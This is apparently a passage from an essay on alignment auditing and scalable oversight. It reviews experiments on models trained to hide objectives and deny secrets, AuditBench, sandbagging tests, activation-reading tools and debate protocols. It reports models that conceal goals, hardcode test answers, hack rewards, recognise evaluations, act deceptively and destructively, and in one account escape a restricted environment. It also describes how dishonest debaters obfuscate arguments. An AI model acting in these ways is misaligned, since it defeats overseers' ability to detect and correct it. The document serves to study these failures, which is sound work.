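Developers have to find a model's goal before they can replace it, and a network could contain a distinct goal that no existing tool can read. Researchers mostly test such tools in auditing games on language models with planted secrets. A tool can do well in these games and still be of little use on a real model, because a planted secret may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and the person looking for it knows that it exists.

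### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four human teams a language model with a hidden objective. Chatbot training often uses a reward model, a program that scores answers by predicting how much people would like them. The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their flaws, even when this made the answers worse.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on an open model. Both versions went through three stages:

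1. The model read invented documents describing 52 flaws. According to the documents, for example, reward models favour answers that recommend films.
2. It practised exploiting the flaws. Anthropic used example answers and reinforcement learning for this, and the replication used pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers.
3. It practised hiding the objective under questioning.

The researchers left five flaws out of the practice. The replicated model had only read about these five but exploited them too, so it had probably learned something more general than a set of separate habits.

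Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and its training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, data searches and unusual ways of questioning the model. The fourth team could only chat with the model and didn't find the objective. No team had the weights without the data, so the game can't show how much internal inspection contributed by itself.

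The data also made the fault unusually easy to find. The invented documents described it, so anyone who came across a few of them would know what to test for. A developer whose model went wrong by accident would have no such documents. Even the evidence from the model's internals partly depended on them, because Anthropic had trained its sparse autoencoder on the same documents.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replayed the game with AI agents, which can start again without remembering the answer. A single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it 42 percent of the time. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. In one run, the interpretability tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent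 then checked this. The tools gave the agent a lead, which is less than Colognese's detector was supposed to provide. The researchers had developed the agents on this game, so the success rates may overstate how well the agents would do on other models.

The replication is a cleaner test of inspection because it used a ready-made sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. Questioning the model hardly worked. One trick is to have the model write the user's next message, since it was trained to keep secrets only in its own replies. Another is to have it continue a third-person description of "the assistant". In Anthropic's game, these tricks revealed information about the flaws in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of attempts, respectively, but in the replication they almost never did.

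The sparse autoencoder did better. One of its 20 most active features fired when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, and also when the model read the invented documents. But the feature also fired on chemistry terms, and the researchers already knew which behaviours to compare it with. They were unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditing team.

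*When are concealment features learned*, a later analysis of the replicated model, reports 43 features that were consistently more active when the model concealed its objective than when it confessed. The analysis used 3,573 pairs of answers that someone had sorted into confessions and concealments, which an auditor could do only if they already knew the objective.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

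Testing tools on one model can't show which ones work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour to four models, using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models to keep the behaviour secret, either by imitating evasive answers or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

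An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses. A second model, which had the right answer, checked whether any guess matched. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The three best tools added a helper model that wrote many varied prompts:

- continuing pieces of raw text: 58.0 percent
- writing the user's side of a conversation: 53.2 percent
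- completing an answer that the agent had begun: 51.6 percent

Without the helper, these techniques did no better than chat.

The five internal tools included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering and the *logit lens*, which converts activations from the middle of a network directly into predicted words. The table shows how much these tools changed the agent's success rate on average, compared with chat alone.

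| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned secrecy | Change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | up 6.7 percentage points |
| Demonstrations | Imitation | less than 1 point |
| Documents | Penalties for confessing | down 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Penalties for confessing | down 3.8 points |

A tool can make an investigation worse by giving the agent false leads. For instance, steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have, and lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 percent.

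Text completion reached 86.6 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and learned secrecy by imitation. These models had read 40,000 documents describing their own behaviour, so when they continue raw text they may reproduce part of one, in which case the agent was reading their training data. On the models that learned from demonstrations and had stricter secrecy training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

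Internal tools helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent uncovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 with each of two prompting tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and no internal tool exposed this behaviour. When the agent had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

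Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but didn't understand it. One model cheated on programming tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Reading an activation correctly and working out what it means for behaviour are separate abilities, and proposals that assume an overseer can "read" goals usually need both.

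*AuditBench* acknowledges that planted behaviours may be easier to find because this kind of training changes only a small, readable part of a network. Faults that develop gradually might be more spread out. That would probably lower the scores and could also change the ranking, because an accidental fault leaves no documents describing it for the prompting tools to draw out.

### What it means to find nothing

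The agents in these games knew that their target had a hidden behaviour, but a developer auditing a new model doesn't know whether it has one, and has no one to pick the right guess out of ten.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. An audit finds such objectives with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the remaining chance of a hidden objective is

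0.1(1 − *d*) / (0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9)

With the 86.6 percent that text completion achieved on the easier models, this is about 1.5 percent. With 22.2 percent, the average across all tools on the hardest models, it is about 8 percent. So a clean result could be very reassuring or almost worthless, depending on which planted models the real one resembles, which nobody knows.

Tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation, also need to avoid false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some models that weren't sandbagging. Extra training can bring out an ability that a sandbagging model was hiding, but it sometimes improved these other models too, so an auditor who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would wrongly flag some of them. The researchers still recommended extra training as a way to remove possible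 sandbagging, which doesn't require knowing which models are doing it.

### Looking for truth without labels

Reading a network involves finding out what it knows as well as finding any hidden objective. ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge had shown that people can't supply the right labels when the evidence misleads them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels.

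They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with each answer, and trained a probe to give each statement a probability of being true. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the two probabilities, the probe tries to minimise

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first part is small when the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1, as they should. The second part is small when the probe gives probabilities far from 0.5. Without it, the probe could output 0.5 every time. The probes were about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

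But properties other than truth have this structure too. The expression equals zero whenever the probe gives 1 to one statement in each pair and 0 to the other, whatever the reason. A probe that picks whichever answer a particular person would give gets a perfect score. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved a general version of this and demonstrated it in experiments. When they added one of two irrelevant words to the prompts at random, the probes often learned to detect the word. When they added a fictional character's opinion, the probes could learn to report that opinion.

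Burns's probe was highly accurate on ordinary questions with known answers, but that gives little reason to trust it on questions where people are mistaken.

### Secret words and hidden facts

In more recent experiments, researchers plant a piece of knowledge in a model so that they can check whether a tool recovers it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) trained models to play Taboo, a game in which the player gives hints about a secret word without saying it. In a model whose word was "smile", the logit lens assigned the word a high probability around layers 30 to 37, though the model never said it. The researchers chose layer 32 for their extraction method after seeing this. That is a sensible way to calibrate a tool, but it relies on other secrets appearing around the same layer.

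*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes models with three kinds of secret. Some had a word to keep hidden, as in the game Taboo, some obeyed a coded instruction, and some answered questions as though they knew whether the user was a man or a woman. All of them denied knowing the secret when asked. A smaller model then tried to guess it from a single exchange, with or without help from a tool.

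On ordinary questions, internal tools improved the guesses in most cases. They gave almost no help on the model as it was before the secret training, so the useful information came from the secret. When the questions asked for the secret directly, starting the model's answer for it worked much better, succeeding over 90 percent of the time on the coded instructions and the user's gender. Internal tools still helped on direct questions, but less, and almost nothing worked for the Taboo word.

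The researchers suggest that a model can refuse to answer without recalling the secret it is hiding, so the secret may not be in its activations at that moment. This matters for any detector of objectives, because an inspector who asks an AI whether it plans to escape might find no trace of a plan if the question didn't activate one. The detector would have to run while the plan was in use, and nobody may know when that is.

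An earlier draft of the paper also shows how easily planted secrets can make a tool look better than it is. The researchers had trained the Taboo and gender models only on examples related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret even when it was irrelevant, and made internal tools unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. They found the fault because they knew how the models had been trained, and they warn that secrets that arise more naturally might be more spread out and harder to extract.

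### Models that explain activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer ordinary questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues collect activations from a model playing Taboo, insert them into the oracle and ask about the model's goal. The oracle's answer includes both the goal and the secret word, "tree". Because the oracle can answer with any sentence, an auditor doesn't need a list of candidate goals, which Colognese and Jose needed for their maze networks.

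This is close to the reporter in ARC's problem and has a similar weakness. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that activations contain enough information for an oracle to reconstruct much of the text the model was reading. The oracle could then answer from the text, as a person would, without using anything else the model had computed. Like a reporter that gives whatever answer people would reach, it would be right unless the text was misleading.

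Current oracles also give made-up or vague answers, and nobody has a reliable way to check whether an answer reflects what the model computed. The 2026 paper proposes partial remedies, such as supplying activations from several layers and positions at once and improving the training conversations. These may produce better answers, but mistakes would still be hard to spot, because an oracle that fails can give a detailed and plausible explanation, whereas a linear probe that fails scores near chance.

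In *AuditBench*, activation oracles were one of the two strongest internal tools. They found the scepticism about regulation in 14 of 16 runs. An agent could check the oracle's answers by talking to the model. This gives some protection against invented answers, as long as the behaviour shows up in conversation.

### What system cards add

A system card is the report a company publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's 2026 system cards include interpretability in the alignment assessment, alongside audits of the model's behavior.

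One use is to find out whether the model recognises a test. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on suppressing internal representations of being evaluated. The section covers automated audits and tests for deception and sycophancy, and continues the kind of experiment that Lindsey's team ran on Sonnet 4.5. Claude Mythos Preview was released in April, and *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of its system card, reports that in about 6.5 percent of turns in an audit, a tool that explains activations indicated that the model took the situation for a safety test without saying so.

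If the figure is roughly right, reading the model's output would miss these cases, so inspection found something that questioning couldn't. But nobody has an independent record of when the model took a situation for a test, so the best available check is to suppress the representation and see whether behaviour changes.

Interpretability has also helped explain misconduct that testers had already noticed. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless or deceptive actions to complete a task. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy think tank, notes that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active during some of these actions. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the later Mythos 5 still occasionally took destructive actions to further a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions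 were transgressive.

A developer would want to know whether a model broke a rule knowingly, because a mistake needs a different remedy. These faults have the advantage that nobody planted them. But the testers looked inside the model only after finding the misconduct, so the cases don't show that inspection would have found it first. A feature labelled "concealment" might also be active because the model is thinking about whether its actions look like concealment.

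The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low and refers to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) for the argument. The *Risk Report* claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training these models received, and the alignment assessment. The evidence from adversarial training supports the claim only if faults that arise in ordinary training are similar enough to those produced by adversarial training, or easier to detect. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in circumstances that are hard to find.

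Outside reviewers haven't settled the matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation organisation METR. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the report, with no opportunity to repeat the internal measurements. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the verdicts on an earlier model were more confident than the methods justified, partly because the models judging its behaviour were largely from the same family and could share its blind spots. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later model, Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that misalignment risk remains low, but says that judgements about risk categories are still ultimately "a function of vibes".

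### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It recovers more information from the middle layers of a network than the logit lens does. The logit lens assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the final layer, while the Jacobian lens measures how each layer's activations affect the model's later output.

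Imagine nudging the activations at one layer slightly in some direction. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final activations, both for the current word and for later ones. Let *h*ₗ,ₜ be the activations at layer *l* and position *t*, and *h*_final,ₜ′ those at the last layer and a later position *t′*, or the same one. The lens averages the effect of small nudges over all such positions and a thousand prompts:

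*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final,ₜ′ / ∂*h*ₗ,ₜ

Researchers read a set of activations by multiplying it by *J*ₗ and applying the model's usual last step, which scores every word. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations tend to make the model say across many contexts. Averaging matters because in a single context an activation might lead to a word only by coincidence.

The words were often in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code containing a bug, the lens showed that it had noticed the bug. During alignment tests, words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared when the model's output didn't mention them. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared, and removing those representations could cause malicious behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise displayed. That result is stronger evidence than a probe score because changing the representations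 changed the behaviour.

The paper calls these representations a workspace, after a theory of the human brain in which many processes share a small amount of information. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently and draw many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Anthropic also published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which includes contributions from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory. The lens's usefulness for auditing doesn't depend on how closely the model's workspace resembles the brain's.

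If a model has to use the workspace to plan a complicated deception, the lens shows an auditor where to look. But most of what the network represents lies outside the workspace, so a harmful habit that needs no deliberation might never appear in the lens's readings. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single unit of text, although the paper has extensions for longer phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the network. The paper describes the lens as approximate and incomplete, so it couldn't serve as the detector in Colognese's scheme.

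The researchers also tried the lens on two models with planted misbehaviour. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that exploited flaws in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. These results are encouraging, but someone who didn't already know about the misbehaviour would have had to pick these words out from many others. "Reward" and "bias" might also appear in a model that avoids exploiting reward models. If the first model was trained on text describing the flaws, as the model in the auditing game was, the words could have come from that text. An objective that nobody had described might not have a convenient name.

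In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the workspace. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement, so in this case they helped cause it. But the experiment also shows that training on what a model would say changes the lens's readings. Developers would need to check that further training of this kind can't produce the right words in the workspace without the right behaviour. Hubinger assigned this problem to tools that remain accurate under training.

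### A test with faults nobody planted

To test whether these tools work on real objectives, researchers need models whose faults arose in ordinary training and are unknown to the auditors. Developers already have some models with faults of this kind. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, an early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a restricted environment and then publicised how it had escaped on public websites. A developer could keep copies of such models from before anyone noticed the fault and mix them with copies of models that later showed no comparable fault.

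Auditors who hadn't worked on the models would divide into four groups. All four could talk to the models. One could also search the training data, another could inspect the models' internals, and a third could do both. The auditors would have to choose their tools in advance. For each model, they would write down whether they expected a serious fault, what the model would do and in what circumstances, and how confident they were. Someone else would then compare these predictions with what had happened.

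The contribution of internal inspection would be

success with all three kinds of access − success with conversation and data only

measured over many models, with a penalty for accusing innocent ones. The groups that inspected the internals should also name the representations they thought responsible, so that researchers could change them and see whether the fault went away.

The same auditors could then seal predictions about a new model before its release and open them a year later. That would test the tools when nobody knew the answer, at least for faults that appear within the year. A model that successfully hid an objective would still be scored as having none, so a detector that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong. To settle such a case, the auditors would have to use the detected objective to predict a situation in which the model would misbehave, then create that situation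 under controlled conditions.

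## How researchers revise an assumption that fails

Suppose a tool searches a network for an objective and finds nothing. The prediction that it would find one rested on at least two claims, that the network has an objective (*H*) and that the tool can detect it (*A*). The failed test supports this argument:

1. If *H* and *A* are both true, the tool finds an objective.
2. The tool found no objective.
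3. So *H* and *A* are not both true.

Logic alone doesn't determine which of the two to give up. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed this out in 1906, arguing that an experiment in physics always tests a group of hypotheses together. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all knowledge, including mathematics. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this problem "holist underdetermination".

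Quine added that a scientist can hold on to any theory "come what may" by changing enough other beliefs. Laudan argues in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that philosophers draw far too strong a conclusion from this, because keeping a theory can be unreasonable even when it involves no contradiction.

Probabilities show how blame can fall unevenly. Suppose a researcher is 90 percent confident that the network has an objective and 60 percent confident in the tool, and treats the two as independent. Suppose also that the tool reports an objective only when both claims are true. The chance of finding nothing is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and after a failed search

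*P*(*H*) = 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46 ≈ 0.78

*P*(*A*) = 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46 ≈ 0.13

She should mostly blame the tool. A colleague who started with the two confidence levels reversed should mostly blame the network, and neither has made a mistake. To resolve their disagreement, someone has to test one of the claims separately, for instance by trying the tool on a network with a planted objective.

### Neptune and Vulcan

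In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and blamed an unseen planet. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within about one degree of that spot. When Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Nobody confirmed it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

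Both revisions protected Newton's laws, so a revision isn't bad just because it protects a theory. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) offered a better criterion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Researchers refuse to give up the claims in a programme's *hard core*, such as Newton's laws. When a prediction fails, they instead change other assumptions, such as the number of planets, which form its *protective belt*.

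A programme is *progressive* if each new version predicts something that neither earlier versions nor rival theories would lead anyone to expect, and some of those predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. The prediction of Neptune was progressive because astronomers then found the planet. They never found Vulcan, but that prediction was at least testable, unlike an excuse, because it specified where to look.

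Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep using Newton's theory during the decades when nobody could fully explain Mercury's orbit. He also allowed that a degenerating research programme might recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, researchers following Lakatos's standard would never have to abandon a programme. This objection is serious for alignment researchers, who may not have decades to wait for a programme to recover.

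### False, too hard or confused

Colognese's critic said that an assumed ability might be too hard to achieve or might never have made sense. An assumption can also be false. Astronomy and physics have examples of all three kinds of failure.

When an assumption turns out to be false, as the existence of the planet Vulcan did, researchers should drop it and everything that depended on it, then look for a weaker claim that the evidence still allows.

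Copernicus's theory, published in 1543, implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves round the Sun. The shift was real, but instruments couldn't detect it until 1838. When an assumption is true but too hard to use, researchers can keep it while they look for a better instrument or an easier case, but they shouldn't plan as if they already had the instrument.

Before Einstein, physicists assumed that two distant events either happened at the same time or didn't. In his theory of relativity, the answer can depend on how the observer is moving. The original question was incomplete because it left out the observer's motion, so a better clock wouldn't have helped. When an assumption fails in this way, researchers have to repair the definition before they run another test, as Colognese and Jose had to when their rule for finding objectives turned out to pick the picture of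 the maze.

Further checks can help explain why a search failed. If the tool also misses objectives that researchers planted, it is probably too weak. If it finds every planted objective but still finds nothing in an ordinary network, there may be nothing to find. If two people agree about everything the network does but disagree about whether it has an objective, the problem may be the definition of "objective".

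### The error neither debater can find

The original proposal for AI debate, by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018, assumed that an honest debater could lead a judge to an error in an opponent's argument. If the argument has a million steps, the honest debater says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After about 20 choices, the judge has one step to check. In theory, a judge with limited time could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems far too long for the judge to work through. But the proof of this assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

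*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The researchers kept finding ways for the dishonest side to win, and changed the rules each time. Dishonest debaters steered away from their weak points, so the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and continue with one of them. Debaters then exploited ambiguous wording, so the researchers let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater, who wouldn't know which part of the argument the debate had moved to. When debaters dragged things out by repeating questions, the researchers made them give up part of their score to choose the next topic.

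Researchers studying debate had no fix for the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. For example, let *x* be the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that *x* isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime because it has no factor in the first range of numbers, none in the second, and so on. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but she would have to factor *x* to say which.

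The physics debates suggested a general recipe for the dishonest debater. He picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right but has only about a 50 percent chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues for it, then picks another. If his answer is wrong and the chances are independent, the probability that ten such subclaims are all true is only about 1 in 1,000. He can then rely on several false subclaims, though nobody knows which ones are false.

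A judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped, less than half the argument already contained about 30 claims. The largest disagreement about a final claim was between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent claims must all be true, then

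0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74 and 0.96³⁰ ≈ 0.29

so a difference of three percentage points on each claim, which few people could judge reliably, decides whether the conclusion is likely.

The assumption was false for debaters with limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could establish only what those debaters had the resources to verify. That would still include some arguments too long for an unaided person to check, but many important decisions would probably require more resources than the debaters had.

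### What the repairs cost

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form people could judge. For example, a programmer would need to document every piece of the code in advance, even though debate was attractive because the judge could examine just one small part.

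A year later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) again let the debaters examine small parts but changed the opponent's task. One debater, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim to examine next and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns a reward if later estimates, or finally the judge, show that she was right.

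Suppose Alice divides the numbers up to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If the judge checked one claim immediately and Alice had said that Bob's estimate was too low, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the other time:

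0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice gains nothing on average from an error she can't locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can produce suitable probabilities with only moderately more computing than Alice uses, provided each claim has few parts. One factor in the amount of computing required is 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The proof builds Bob's strategy with a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that a good strategy exists, but training would still have to find it.

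This repair requires the argument to meet a condition called *stability*. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance that its conclusion changes is never more than ρ × ε. When ρ is small, scattered mistakes are unlikely to change the conclusion. The table shows ρ for three ways of supporting a claim, along with ρ⁵, which is roughly how many debates it would take to catch a lie if the argument had five levels of the same kind.

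| How the evidence supports the claim | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 steps of a proof must be correct | 99 | about 9.5 billion |
| 50 of 99 papers support it, and a majority is needed | 50 | about 310 million |
| Two-thirds of the papers support it, and a majority is needed | 4 | 1,024 |

In the last row, a critic would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting papers to remove the majority, which is where the 4 comes from. In the second row, overturning one paper would be enough.

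An honest Alice can lose if the only argument she knows is unstable, because Bob can be very wrong about the conclusion while being almost right about every part. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety, because debate without it may reject true answers but still doesn't reward false ones. The exception is an argument made stable by collecting many independent pieces of evidence for each claim. Safety then also depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol can't check. For example, twenty papers might all rely on the same faulty dataset.

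Beth Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the summary, but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She had always seen the problem as how to tell honest, delicate arguments from dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both kinds doesn't solve the examples from 2020. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate, thought many people who knew about the problem should change their views significantly, and wanted to know how often questions have stable arguments in practice.

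I think of this as a real advance by Lakatos's standard only if that question has an encouraging answer.

 

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, later strengthened the theory without extending it to more questions. In their protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random using calculated probabilities. If Alice is lying, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee applies to every question, whereas the earlier one applied only on average.

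Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which answers questions but has no other known properties. Every earlier theory of debate treated it that way, so the proof shows which assumption researchers have to change next. A repair that only protected debate from criticism wouldn't show this. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions a different assumption, that theorists should describe an AI's abilities by a class of problems it can solve, and argues for making learning central to the theory.

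Experiments have begun to test whether debate helps in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6 percent without a critic, 74.7 percent with one, and 77.3 percent for a model rewarded directly for correct answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and rewarding correct answers directly.

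The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The limit fixed this, but it also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. These debates also had only a single critique of a complete solution, so they didn't test whether debaters can handle obfuscated arguments spread over many rounds.

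### Features that depend on who is looking

Sparse autoencoders began with a more specific hope. A network seems to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, so researchers supposed that each layer's activations are sums of a few "features" from a long list. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the list. It describes an activation vector *x* as

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *fₙdₙ*

where each *d* is a direction and most of the strengths *f* are zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises large or numerous strengths. Many researchers hoped that the directions would be the units in which the network itself computes.

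The penalty can work against that hope. Suppose a network has one direction for "starts with S" and another, at right angles, for the word "short". Whenever "short" appears, both are present with strength 1, so a penalty that adds up the strengths is 2. If the autoencoder instead learns a single combined direction for "short", it can reconstruct the same activations with a strength of √2, about 1.41, which lowers the penalty. The feature labelled "starts with S" then does not activate on "short", even though the word starts with S, so its label is wrong in a way that is easy to miss. David Chanin and colleagues found errors of this kind in 2024 and named them feature absorption.

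Other results cast doubt on whether there was one correct list of features. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and in one large case only about 30 percent of the features matched. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues showed that features could often be divided further. For example, a feature for Einstein split into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The assumption of a single correct list may never have made sense, because the right level of detail could depend on what someone wants to know.

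Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published its negative results in March 2025. The team wanted to detect harmful requests, including kinds its detectors hadn't seen in training. An ordinary linear probe did this almost perfectly. A detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new kinds of request. Probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the reconstruction had probably lost something relevant. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

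The team made autoencoders a lower priority, and its later turn to pragmatic interpretability followed the same reasoning. It still reported one success, in which the features quickly exposed misleading patterns in its own dataset. Replying to the negative results, Kenny Peng and colleagues similarly argued that autoencoders might still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label. Probes need labelled examples, so they usually work better when researchers already know what they want to detect.

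This narrower claim has the advantage of being testable. It predicts that auditors with autoencoders will notice hidden behaviour that other auditors miss. The results so far are mixed. In *AuditBench*, an autoencoder helped an agent uncover one model's scepticism about regulation, but two prompting tools did so more reliably. Anthropic's researchers still use related methods to trace how features affect one another, and they check the results by changing the features. They have given up on a complete inventory of features, so nobody can now argue that a network has no deceptive objective because the inventory contains no feature for one.

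### A programme its leaders stopped believing in

MIRI's main research push ended without a decisive experiment. In 2017, the institute began looking for new foundations for AI systems that would be easier to understand and align than ordinary neural networks. In December 2020, Malo Bourgon wrote in MIRI's strategy update that this effort had largely failed. Progress had been slow, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the work to keep it as the institute's main focus.

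MIRI's failed assumption was mostly about how hard the work would be and how long it would take. Its researchers were making progress too slowly, but they hadn't shown that such foundations were impossible. Outsiders couldn't check this diagnosis because MIRI had kept most of the work private by default since 2018, fearing that it might speed up dangerous AI. As a result, other researchers couldn't learn which ideas had failed and why, or notice if one of them needed only a small repair.

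MIRI spent some time looking for a replacement. In late 2021 it offered prizes for a collection of stories annotated with the thoughts behind them, to help train language models that show their reasoning. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication before technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued for an international halt to developing superintelligent AI.

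MIRI kept its central belief that building superintelligence with current methods would be catastrophic, but replaced an assumption about what researchers could achieve with one about what governments could agree to. A halt would give researchers more time even if MIRI were wrong about which technical methods could work, so the change isn't necessarily a way to protect that belief. But the new problem depends on several governments, whereas a small team could work on the old one alone.

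### Reasoning that a model writes down

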